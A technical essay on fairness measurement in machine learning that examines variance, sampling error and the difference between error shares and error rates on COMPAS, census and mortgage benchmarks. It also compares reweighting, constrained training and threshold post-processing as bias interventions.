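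Variance cannot explain the gaps on the larger datasets. On the Income and Texas tasks, each group's figures have standard deviations of only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so almost any run would show the same 4-point gap. Calling these tasks close to fair therefore means judging the consequences of a 4-point gap to be tolerable. In Texas, that gap means 40 more wrongly predicted refusals per 1,000 Hispanic applicants than per 1,000 others.

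The claim also covers only error rates. On COMPAS, the average logistic regression model predicted rearrest for 45.3% of non-white defendants and 30.8% of white ones. On Old Adult, it predicted a high income for 26.5% of men and 8.2% of women, and on the Texas data it predicted approval for 78.0% of non-Hispanic applicants and 64.7% of Hispanic ones. Much of the difference between groups reflects different base rates, which is why Hardt and colleagues objected to statistical parity. But a researcher with reason to aim for parity would still find large, persistent gaps on these benchmarks.

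Cooper and colleagues also reduced race to white and non-white, so their figures would not show a gap between Black and Asian borrowers, for example, and gaps in opposite directions within the non-white group could cancel out. They list finer groups as future work.

The error margins in the appendix can be misleading. The appendix gives the COMPAS false positive gap for logistic regression as 2.1 ± 0.0 points, while the main text gives 2.1 ± 1.8. The 0.0 matches the difference between the two groups' standard deviations, which is zero whenever both groups are equally noisy. The 1.8 combines the two standard deviations, so it is a better guide to how much the gap varies.

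### Error from the test set

On COMPAS, the three forests with the largest false positive gaps against non-white defendants all came from one of the ten splits, and the three with the largest total-error gaps against white defendants all came from another. Cooper and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. It would be an odd coincidence if only the training sample mattered, which suggests that the gaps depended partly on which defendants were in the test set.

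Sampling theory gives the size of this effect. For two groups with error shares p₁ and p₂ and test samples of n₁ and n₂ people:

standard error of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

A test set of 30% of COMPAS has about 1,850 defendants, roughly 1,220 non-white and 630 white. With false positive shares of 14.8% and 12.5%, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points. Cooper and colleagues' standard deviations imply the same figure, since √(1.1² + 1.3²) is also 1.7. The 95% margin is 3.3 points either way, more than the average gap of 2.3. One COMPAS test set is therefore too small to show whether the false positive shares differ. Dividing by true negatives alone would make the error larger, because each calculation would include fewer people.

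Training more models and testing them on the same people doesn't reduce this error, because the sample stays just as unrepresentative. Repeating the random split reduces it only up to a point, because the dataset is itself a sample. Even if all 6,167 defendants served as test cases, the standard error would be about 0.9 points. The average gap of 2.3 points therefore has a margin of error of roughly 1.8 points, so the persistent gap on COMPAS is probably small but not zero.

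A larger test set doesn't reduce variance from training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accents. When they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for sampling error became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

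Auditors who examine one finished model face only the sampling problem, but it can be severe. In *Access Denied* (2025), the true selection rates of the two groups differed by 7 percentage points, but a quarter of the audits with 500 people, and more than a tenth of those with 1,000, identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

Small groups raise the same difficulty in ordinary benchmarks. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) report an experiment on COMPAS with groups defined by more than one attribute, using 20 random splits. Under a simple cutoff on the measured gap, one small group showed a violation in about half the splits. A test based on confidence intervals gave the same result for that group in every split. For small groups, though, such consistency may only mean that the interval is always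 too wide to rule out equal treatment. In other cases, the test detected a small gap in a large group that the cutoff missed.

The interval also shows which verdicts could easily change for reasons other than sampling. *Same Model, Different People* tested whether pass-or-fail verdicts, with a cutoff of 0.05, changed when the numerical settings used to run a model changed. Of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained the cutoff, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. The verdicts share records, so they are not 60 independent tests, but the difference supports treating a verdict as unsettled when its interval includes the cutoff.

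### Earlier and later evidence

Researchers had noticed unstable fairness results before Cooper and colleagues. In 2019, Friedler and colleagues, who prepared the versions of COMPAS and Old Adult that Cooper and colleagues used, reported that the effects of interventions were sensitive to the random split between training and test data. In 2021, Forde and colleagues argued that fairness research was overlooking variance, and Qian and colleagues followed with a broad study of deep learning. Cooper and colleagues note that deep learning has several sources of randomness that are hard to separate. Ganesh and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2023 experiments on data order.

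These studies showed that fairness gaps vary. Cooper and colleagues also claimed that the average gap is usually small, but more recent evidence supports the first point better than the second.

The most detailed recent example is the speech recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues, who adapted an existing model with 460 hours of recordings and compared the effect of the seed with that of one design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the age and gender gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. The six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points on recordings like those used in training, so the usual accuracy check would not have identified the less fair models.

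The effect depended on the data. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered less than compression for most measures. Black speakers had the highest error rate at every level of compression, and the seed mainly changed the size of the gap. In the COMPAS forests, by contrast, the gap could favor either group.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude from their results that the difference between two systems, each trained only once, should exceed 2.77 standard deviations before anyone interprets it. The multiplier is 1.96 × √2 because both results vary. For the lender with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is almost 14 points, so an apparent gain of 8 would be too small to interpret. They caution that their standard deviations come from six runs and are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

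Image classifiers can have a large and stable gap between groups before any intervention. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), ordinary models trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, had an accuracy gap between groups of 6.76 points, with a standard deviation of 0.34. If the average gap were zero, run-to-run variance would almost never produce one this large. A finding based mostly on tables of census, court and credit records therefore may not hold for photographs.

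### When an institution uses only one model

A court or a bank normally uses one model, often for years, and the people it assesses experience that model's gap. If half of all possible models have a 5-point gap against one group and the other half have a 5-point gap against the other group, the average gap is zero, but every institution still ends up with an unfair model. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that no individual model necessarily attains the average gap they report, and they would deploy an ensemble instead of a single model. They also say that reliable violations of fairness metrics in real systems should concern people.

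Singh and Castillo report that external auditors of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison system's risk tool, found significant differences in its false positive rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The possibility that another training run would have produced a smaller difference does not help a foreign prisoner whose parole decision relied on that score.

A researcher testing an intervention needs to know the average gap, which shows whether a training procedure and its data systematically disadvantage a group. The typical gap is more useful to an institution that trains once and uses the result, because it shows how unfair a model to expect. Once the model is in use, its own gap, measured on enough people, matters more than either.

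That measurement still contains sampling error, and the correction depends on where the variation comes from. Return to the average gap of 2 points and the standard deviation of 5, and suppose that training contributes a standard deviation of 4 and the test set a standard deviation of 3 (4² + 3² = 5²). For a deployed model with a measured gap of 10 points, the best estimate of its real gap is:

2 + 4²/(4² + 3²) × (10 − 2) = 7.1 points

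Most of the measured gap is real in this case, so an intervention on this model would have a real gap to correct. If all the variation came from the test set, the best estimate of the gap would be only 2 points. Testing this model on more people would improve the estimate for it, but more training runs would not help much.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined a vendor's early-warning system and repeated a bias-mitigation step with 20 different seeds. The results by gender and residency were identical every time, including a 77.3% false positive rate for the international group. This shows that the mitigation step is repeatable, but not how much the gap between groups would change if the vendor retrained its model.

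An institution that can retrain could also train several models and use one with a small gap and similar accuracy. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that a model picked at random from a set of similarly accurate ones may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory model in the set. The institution would need to test its chosen model again on new people, because the smallest of several measured gaps is small partly by chance.

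## How the denominator of an error rate changes the baseline gap

Cooper and colleagues report small gaps on COMPAS in error shares, which divide each type of error by everyone in a group. Equalized odds concerns error rates, which divide false positives by the number of people who were not rearrested and false negatives by the number who were. With rates instead of shares, the false positive gap grows from about 2 percentage points to more than 8, and the false negative gap grows from about 2 to 15.

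### A check on published error rates

A reader can tell rates from shares without seeing the data. If p is a group's base rate, its total error is:

total error = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × false negative rate

The total is a weighted average of the two rates, so it must lie between them. The sum of the two rates exceeds the total by p × false positive rate + (1 − p) × false negative rate, so they add up to the total only if both are zero. Shares always add up to the total, since every error is either a false positive or a false negative.

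In their largest COMPAS experiment, Cooper and colleagues report a total error of 0.333, a false positive rate of 0.140 and a false negative rate of 0.192. The total is larger than either rate and nearly equal to their sum, 0.332, so both rates must be shares of all predictions, not of the actual negatives and positives. The two rates also sum to the total, within rounding, for the single models on every dataset in the appendix. The same is true in the conference version, where the rates for random forests on COMPAS are 17.3% and 19.3% and the total is 36.6%.

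The paper's text, however, defines the false positive rate in the standard way, as the probability of a positive prediction given a negative label. The appendix also concludes that the average model on COMPAS and German Credit is close to parity under equal opportunity and equalized odds, which are both conditions on rates. The arithmetic shows which quantity is in the tables, but not whether the mismatch came from the code or the labelling.

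### Recovering the base rates

Converting shares to rates requires each group's base rate. The appendix doesn't list base rates, but it does give the share of each group for whom the models predict a positive outcome. Subtracting the false positives leaves the true positives, and adding the false negatives then gives everyone with a positive label:

base rate = predicted positive share − false positive share + false negative share

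For logistic regression, the base rate is 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3, or 48.9%, for non-white defendants and 30.8 − 12.6 + 20.7, or 38.9%, for white defendants. Decision trees and random forests give the same answers to within 0.1 points, as they should, because the base rate depends on the data and not on the model. If the published figures were rates, there would be no reason to expect this agreement.

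On Old Adult, the results for all three types of model imply that about 11.4% of women and 31.7% of men have a high income. The figure for women fits Ding and colleagues' finding that $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's income in the census data.

### COMPAS in rates

The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by 1 − p, and the false negative rate is the false negative share divided by p. The table shows these rates for the 100,100 logistic regression models, converted from the shares that Cooper and colleagues published.

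| | Non-white | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| False positive share | 14.8% | 12.5% | 2.3 |
| False positive rate | 29.0% | 20.5% | 8.5 |
| False negative share | 18.5% | 20.7% | −2.2 |
| False negative rate | 37.8% | 53.2% | −15.4 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, the average model wrongly flags 29% of non-white defendants and about 20% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it misses more than half of white defendants and fewer than 40% of non-white defendants. The model therefore violates both conditions of equalized odds, and the gaps are in the same directions as in ProPublica's audit.

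The contrast is sharpest for decision trees. Their gaps in shares are 0.2 and 0.3 points, which looks like near parity, but their gaps in rates are about 6 and 10 points. For random forests, the gaps in rates are about 9 and 12 points.

Rates are noisier than shares because their denominators include fewer people. A COMPAS test set has roughly 620 non-white and 380 white defendants with no new arrest, so the standard error of the false positive gap rises from 1.7 points to 2.7. But the gap grows much more than its standard error. With rates, the 95% margin on one test set is 5.4 points, well below the gap of 8.5, whereas with shares the margin was larger than the gap. The false negative gap of 15.4 points has a margin of 7.4. One test set is therefore usually enough to detect both gaps, but not to measure them precisely.

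The conversion also explains part of the difference between these results and ProPublica's. ProPublica's 22-point gap in false positive rates would be only about 9 points as a share of everyone in each group (using the non-white base rate as an approximation for black defendants). The 22 points should therefore be compared with the 8.5-point gap in rates here, and the 9 points with the 2.3-point gap in shares. On either measure, Northpointe's score has a considerably larger gap than a newly trained model. ProPublica used a different score, cutoff and racial grouping, any of which could contribute to the difference.

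Individual models' gaps also change when measured in rates instead of shares. Among the 1,010 random forests, the largest false positive gap against non-white defendants was 10 points in shares. That forest's rates are about 39% for non-white and 17% for white defendants, a gap of nearly 23 points. The forest at the opposite extreme had a gap in shares of nearly 4 points against white defendants, but its rates are almost equal, at about 34% for non-white and 35% for white defendants. These rates are approximate because the base rates vary a little between test sets. False negatives follow the same pattern. Even in the three forests whose false negative shares were least favorable to non-white defendants, the false negative rate is slightly higher for white defendants.

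Cooper and colleagues describe individual COMPAS models as unfair to one group or the other, and their average as "essentially fair". But when the gap is measured in rates, the forests differ mainly in its size and hardly at all in which group it disadvantages, so averaging them cancels little of it. A published false positive gap of 10 points on COMPAS need not come from an unlucky run, since the average forest has a gap of 9 points.

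### Old Adult and a reversed gap

On Old Adult, the conversion reverses the false negative gap. A false negative here is a high earner who the model predicts will earn less than $50,000. The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| False positive share | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| False negative share | 5.5% | 12.2% |
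| False negative rate | 48.2% | 38.5% |

The model seems to miss men more than twice as often as women when errors are measured as shares, but when they are measured as rates, it misses 48% of high-earning women and 38% of high-earning men. The gap also reverses for random forests and decision trees, and in each case the gap in rates is between 9 and 10 points.

Women's false negative share is low mainly because few women in the data are high earners. The share can't exceed women's base rate of 11.4%, so even a model that missed every high-earning woman would have a lower share for women than the 12.2% that logistic regression has for men. Judged by shares, that model would seem to favor women.

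Cooper and colleagues already count Old Adult as an exception to their claim that most benchmarks are close to fair, so converting the shares to rates doesn't add an exception, but it changes what an intervention would have to correct. A researcher working from the shares would try to miss fewer high earners among men, which would widen the gap in rates.

### Why shares understate the gaps

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* relates the two quantities in a proof about the best decision threshold. Cruz and Hardt write the probability that a member of a group is a false positive as the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with a negative label. They need this product to add up the loss from errors over a whole group. The share of a group that are false positives is the right quantity for that purpose, or for estimating how many errors to expect per 1,000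 applicants, but it doesn't measure the risk of a wrong decision for someone who would repay a loan or not reoffend.

The group with the higher error rate tends to have a smaller proportion of people who could be subject to that error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated population in which a calibrated score and a single threshold apply to two groups. The group with more positive labels has more false positives per negative label, but fewer false negatives per positive label. It also has proportionally fewer people who could be false positives, and more who could be false negatives. Converting the rates into shares of each group therefore multiplies the higher false positive rate by a smaller number and the lower false negative rate by a larger one, so both gaps shrink.

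An identity that Chouldechova published in 2017 makes the effect exact. If PPV is the positive predictive value, meaning the proportion of positive predictions that are correct, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives the false positive share and cancels the 1 − p in the denominator. If two groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates would be proportional to p/(1 − p), and their false positive shares would be proportional to p. With the COMPAS base rates, the non-white group's false positive rate would be 50% higher than the white group's, but its share would be only 26% higher.

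Shares can also show a gap when the rates are equal. In the simulated population, the base rates are 50% and 30%, and lowering one group's threshold brings both false positive rates to 26.9%. The shares are then 13.5% and 18.8%, so a successful intervention would appear to have created a gap of more than 5 points. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that a classifier that gives everyone a positive prediction has a false positive rate of 1 in both groups and therefore no disparity. On COMPAS, this classifier's false positive shares would be 51.1% and 61.1%.

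Shares also depend on how the dataset was assembled. Barenstein's correction to ProPublica's file lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. A model that wrongly flags 20% of people with no new arrest in both files has a false positive share of 11.0% on the original and 12.8% on the corrected one.

### The larger datasets in rates

The same conversion works for the census, credit card and mortgage data. The table gives the gaps for logistic regression in percentage points, as the first group's rate minus the second's. The converted gaps are accurate to about a percentage point because the published shares are rounded. The table omits German Credit because its gaps are too noisy to interpret before or after conversion.

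| Task and groups | False positive gap: shares | False positive gap: rates | False negative gap: shares | False negative gap: rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women and men | 4.0 | 3.3 | −4.9 | −4.1 |
| Income, non-white and white | −0.6 | −3.5 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Employment, women and men | 8.1 | 11.2 | −3.1 | −4.4 |
| Employment, non-white and white | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Public Coverage, women and men | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 4.2 |
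| Public Coverage, non-white and white | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Taiwan Credit, women and men | −0.7 | −1.0 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| HMDA New York, non-white and white | −0.2 | −15.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| HMDA New York, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | −0.8 | −14.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| HMDA New York, women and men | 0.2 | −2.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| HMDA Texas, non-white and white | 1.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| HMDA Texas, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | −0.6 | −11.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
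| HMDA Texas, women and men | −0.4 | −6.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

With COMPAS and Old Adult included, the conversion raises the number of tasks with a gap above 3 points from 4 of 15 to 10 of 15. With random forests, the number rises from 2 to 9. But the false negative gap on Taiwan Credit nearly disappears, and both gaps between women and men on the Income task shrink slightly.

The choice of denominator changes the gap most in the mortgage data. A false positive there is an applicant whom a lender refused but the model approves. In New York, logistic regression approves 54% of the white applicants whom lenders refused and 38% of the non-white ones. Lenders refused fairly few applicants, and a smaller proportion of white ones, so false positives make up almost equal shares of all white and non-white applicants, at 11.5% and 11.3%. The model also refuses 12% of the non-white applicants whom lenders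 accepted, compared with 7% of the white ones. Run-to-run variance can't explain gaps of this size, because the standard deviations on these datasets are below one percentage point even after conversion to these rates.

Whether most benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention therefore depends on the denominator. That description is reasonable for the shares, but most of these tasks violate equalized odds by more than 3 points.

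### The census income task in two studies

Cruz and Hardt also trained unmodified models on the census income task, as a baseline for comparing interventions, and measured gaps in rates. Their most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 16 percentage points between White and Black people. When they also included Asian people and people of some other race, the gap for the most accurate model was 38 points. Cooper and colleagues' gaps by race on the same task, measured in shares, are at most 0.6 points for logistic regression.

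| | Cooper and colleagues | Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Region | California | Whole United States |
| Racial groups | White and non-white | White and Black, or four groups |
| Models | Average over many runs | Most accurate of 1,000 models |
| Metric | Each gap separately, in shares | Larger of the two gaps in rates, for the pair of groups furthest apart |
| Gap | 0.6 and 0.0 points | 16 points (two groups), 38 points (four groups) |

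Converting to rates and taking the larger gap raises the California figure to 6.3 points for logistic regression and about 4 for random forests. Cruz and Hardt compare true positive rates rather than false negative rates, but the gap is the same size because the two rates add up to 1. The denominator explains some of the difference between the studies, but a gap of 6.3 points is still well below 16.

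The grouping by race probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Cruz and Hardt's results, the gap more than doubled when they added two groups and kept the country and the metric the same. Combining everyone who isn't white into one group averages over the differences between those groups. California may also differ from the country overall, and a single highly accurate model may have a different gap from the average logistic regression. The published results don't separate these effects.

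Other results from Cruz and Hardt partly support the close-to-fair claim. With only White and Black people in the data, the most accurate models had gaps below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two of them, employment and moving house. They advise against using two racial groups to test interventions on those two tasks, because ordinary models already have very low disparities. The converted employment gaps by race in California, 1.1 and 2.0 points, are similarly small.

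### Arbitrary predictions after the conversion

This arithmetic doesn't affect the measurements of arbitrariness, because self-consistency doesn't use the recorded labels. The findings on COMPAS and Old Adult therefore still hold. The share of a group whose self-consistency falls below 0.75 is meant to be a share of everyone in the group. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* likewise treats comparing how often predictions flip in each group as a very different notion of fairness from comparing error rates.

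*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation that restates the self-consistency results, uses COMPAS to argue that a learning process can come close to satisfying fairness metrics while many of its predictions are unstable. This argument needs a different example, because COMPAS isn't close to satisfying equalized odds when errors are measured as rates. The Public Coverage task is close when the groups are women and men. With random forests, the gap between the groups is about 1 point in false positive rate and under 3 points in false negative rate, yet 48% of women and 48% of men have a self-consistency below 0.75.

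## How the interventions work and how they compare on equal terms

Most of the benchmark tasks have a gap in error rates between groups of more than 3 percentage points. Averaging over more runs won't remove this gap, but an intervention might. Reweighting changes the training data, constrained training changes the learning algorithm, and post-processing changes the decision thresholds. In practice, all three move the line between approval and refusal for each group, differing mainly in how directly they do so.

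### Reweighting

A model learns a link between group and label because the training data contain one. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, remove the link by giving every training example a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of group and label would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. Suppose 30 of the 60 people in Group A and 10 of the 40 people in Group B have a positive label.

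| | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 30 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 24 |
| Group A, negative | 30 | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 36 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | 16 |
| Group B, negative | 30 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 24 |

After weighting, positives make up 24 of 60 in Group A and 16 of 40 in Group B, or 40% of each group. Weighting leaves the labels unchanged, and the model doesn't need anyone's group as an input when it makes a prediction.

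Kamiran and Calders expected a model trained on balanced data to make more balanced predictions, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The weights are meant to produce statistical parity by equalizing base rates in the training data, so any change in false positive and false negative rates is a side effect.

Reweighting can increase run-to-run variance because it relies more heavily on rare examples. In the table, Group B's 10 positives are a quarter of all positives but carry 40% of their weight. By a common approximation, a weighted sample is worth (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted examples, so the 40 positives are worth about 36, a small loss. If Group B had only 2 positives and 38 negatives, each positive in Group B would have a weight of 6.4. The two would still carry 40% of the positives' weight, and the 32 positives in the data would be worth only about 11. Another training sample, with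 two different Group B positives, could produce a noticeably different model.

Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women are accepted. The one rejected man gets a weight of 2, which is half the total weight of all rejected applicants. A bootstrap sample of ten would omit him about 35% of the time, leaving no rejected man to give more weight to.

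Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer a version that resamples the data in the same proportions. Its simplest form duplicates and drops people at random, which adds another source of variation between runs.

### Constrained training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set up training as a game. One player is the learner, which picks a model with few errors. The other sets penalties for violating a fairness constraint, such as a limit on how far any group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate. The game proceeds as follows:

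1. Start with the same penalty on every constraint.
2. Convert the penalties into a cost for approving or refusing each training example, and train an ordinary model to minimize the total cost.
3. Measure how far that model violates each constraint, and shift the penalties towards the constraints it violates most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain much by changing strategy.
5. Keep all the models trained along the way, and pick one of them at random for each prediction.

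For statistical parity, the penalties raise or lower the loss assigned to approving members of a group. Suppose that at some point in the game, they add 0.2 to the loss for approving a Group A applicant and subtract 0.3 for a Group B applicant, while an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1. For an applicant who will repay with probability q, refusing has an expected loss of q, and approving has an expected loss of 1 − q plus the group's adjustment. The rule that minimizes expected loss approves Group A applicants when q is above 0.6 and Group B applicants when q is above 0.35. A learner that sees the group and estimates q well therefore arrives at group-specific thresholds indirectly. The same calculation works for equalized odds, where the adjustments also depend on the recorded label, as long as the penalties are moderate.

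If the model isn't given a person's group, it has to approximate these thresholds using features related to group membership. Agarwal and colleagues consider it an advantage that their models don't need this input, because a lender may not know an applicant's race or may not be allowed to use it.

The game usually ends in a mixture of models because a single model may not meet the constraint exactly. The learner might produce a model with a 6-point gap under slightly weaker penalties and one with a 2-point gap in the opposite direction under slightly stronger penalties. Using the first model for a quarter of predictions and the second for the rest brings the average gap to zero. A developer who wants a single fixed model can try a grid of penalties and choose the best result, but that model will be somewhat less accurate or meet the constraint less closely. Such a grid could reach the weights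 used in reweighting, so reweighting amounts to fixing one of the many settings that constrained training searches over.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how badly the finished mixture can violate the constraint on new people. Small cells also matter here because they loosen that limit. For each constraint, the part of the limit due to sampling shrinks as the number of training examples it covers (n) grows, typically in proportion to 1/√n. For equalized odds, each constraint covers people in one group with one label. The sampling part is about three times as large with ten such people as with ninety, however large the rest of the dataset is.

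### Post-processing

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and choose a threshold for each group. Every threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the group's ROC curve, which runs from the point where the lender approves nobody to the point where it approves everybody. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. With one fixed threshold per group, they can share a point only where their curves meet, which may be only at the two ends or at a point that represents a bad lending policy.

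The following invented figures describe a score that predicts repayment better in Group A than in Group B.

| | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strict threshold | 10% | 48% |
| Group A, middle threshold | 20% | 68% |
| Group A, lenient threshold | 50% | 96% |
| Group B, chosen threshold | 20% | 60% |

No single threshold gives Group A a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 60%, because the threshold with a 20% false positive rate has a true positive rate of 68%. The lender can reach both targets by applying the strict threshold to a randomly chosen three quarters of Group A's applicants and the lenient one to the rest. The false positive rate is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20%, and the true positive rate is 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 96 = 60%, both matching Group B's. Group A applicants who score between the two thresholds have a one-in-four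 chance of approval, so their outcome depends on a random draw as well as on their score.

This step does not help Group B. It only makes the lender's decisions about Group A worse, lowering the share of good borrowers approved from 68% to 60% at the same false positive rate. In general, the group with the least accurate predictions determines what exact equalized odds can achieve. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to improve predictions for that group.

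Equal opportunity doesn't require randomization, because each group only has to reach a certain true positive rate, and some fixed threshold will do that. A relaxed form of equalized odds often doesn't require it either. In the example, a lender that tolerates an 8-point gap could use the middle threshold for Group A and approve more good borrowers.

Hardt and colleagues also describe a version for when only yes-or-no predictions are available, which changes some of those predictions at random. It uses less information than the version based on scores. Comparisons that include "equalized odds post-processing" may use either version, so a poor result for the yes-or-no version isn't evidence against thresholds on scores.

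Hardt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect thresholds to do well. They prove that if a score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's probability, then thresholds on that score are close to the best possible predictor satisfying equalized odds. The extra loss is at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference between the distributions of the actual and ideal scores within any combination of group and outcome. If d is 0.01 and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the extra loss is below 0.03. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing is far from optimal, so how well it works in practice depends on how often real data resemble those cases.

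Kamiran and Calders reached a related conclusion for statistical parity in 2011. They treated group-specific cutoffs as the theoretical upper limit for methods that make predictions without using a person's group. They then set cutoffs aside because they wanted models of this kind.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Experiments seemed to show the opposite. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues compared constrained training with post-processing, reweighting and relabeling on Adult, COMPAS, a law school dataset and a Dutch census. Constrained training matched or beat the others. Post-processing reduced the gap between groups to about zero but sometimes made more errors. Reweighting often left a substantial gap, though it stayed accurate. Many later papers also reported better results than post-processing.

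In 2023, Cruz and Hardt argued that papers had distorted comparisons of interventions by applying them to different underlying models and allowing different gaps. Suppose a paper reports that a constrained gradient boosting model (which combines many small decision trees) has 80% accuracy and a 5-point gap, while post-processed logistic regression has 77% accuracy and no gap. The constrained training might have contributed nothing to the 3-point advantage, because gradient boosting may produce better scores and allowing a 5-point gap makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

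Post-processing software usually aimed for exact equality between groups because there was a simple algorithm for it, whereas most other methods only came close. Cruz and Hardt wrote the relaxed problem, which allows a small gap, as a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. The program chooses a point under each group's ROC curve to minimize the total loss, while keeping the groups' false positive rates within r of each other, and their true positive rates too. With r set to 0.05, post-processing can be compared with any method that leaves a 5-point gap.

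Agarwal and colleagues tried to compare methods at similar gaps by looking at cases where the remaining disparities were statistically indistinguishable. But their COMPAS test set had only about 2,000 people, too few to reliably distinguish gaps that differ by several points, so some of the advantage they found may have come from a slightly looser constraint.

### Unprocessing

To deal with the difference in underlying models, Cruz and Hardt reverse the intervention, which they call unprocessing. They take the scores of a model trained for fairness and choose whichever group thresholds give the highest accuracy, with no fairness constraint at all. This shows how accurate the model's scores are when nothing holds them back. The full procedure for each dataset is:

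1. Split the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods, each with randomly chosen settings.
3. Unprocess all 1,000 on the validation data.
4. Select the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
5. Post-process that model's scores at every tolerated gap from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point, until the constraint no longer has any effect.
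6. On the test data, compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models.

In the invented example above, the researcher would first unprocess the constrained gradient boosting model. If its accuracy rose to 81% and an ordinary gradient boosting model reached 82%, the ordinary model would have the better scores. For a fair comparison, the researcher would then post-process those scores to a 5-point gap and compare the resulting accuracy with the original 80%.

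Before unprocessing, the constrained models on the census income task were far from the ordinary ones, with lower accuracy and smaller gaps. After unprocessing, the two sets overlapped on both measures. This suggests that training under a constraint had mostly shifted the groups' cutoffs and left the information in the scores largely intact, as expected from the calculation with surcharges and discounts.

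### Results for 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five were the national census tasks, each tested with four racial groups and again with two, and the sixth was MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. The 20 methods were four ordinary types of model, eight pairings of a model with pre-processing, and eight with in-processing. The in-processing methods included both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' approach.

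On every dataset and at every tolerated gap, applying thresholds to the single most accurate model gave accuracy at least as high as any other model's, within 95% confidence intervals. Constrained training was the next best method. The pre-processing methods either removed little of the gap or lost a lot of accuracy.

Post-processing was also much faster. Solving for the thresholds took a few seconds, while constrained training took ten to a hundred times as long as training an ordinary model. Post-processing also controlled the remaining gap more precisely, because models trained under a constraint varied widely in how closely they met it.

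Fairness training may still have been useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model was trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed to remove the fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods sometimes produce better scores because they use more computing power. The differences may also be partly chance. The smallest census task has about 120,000 validation cases, so an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, and a chance difference of that size could easily determine which of 1,000 models ranks first.

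The confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation data, so they cover sampling error in the test set but not variation between training samples. Each dataset had one split, and the 50 models for each method used the same training data with different settings. Leaving out training-sample variation probably matters little for group averages when there are hundreds of thousands of training cases, but it matters more on MEPS, which had 23,380 training cases and by far the widest intervals. Post-processing matched the other methods on MEPS too, but with intervals that wide, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for another method.

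The study has other limits:

- **Data.** All six datasets are tables. Cruz and Hardt suggest that thresholds do well on tables because gradient boosting already produces nearly ideal scores for them, which may not be true of models for images or text.
- **Fairness metric.** The experiments cover only equalized odds and its relaxed form.
- **Methods.** Reweighting was not among the 20, so its ranking has to come from other experiments.
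- **Individuals.** Cruz and Hardt didn't measure self-consistency, and choosing the more accurate of two near-tied models doesn't make its predictions less arbitrary.

### Extensions to other metrics, scores and combinations

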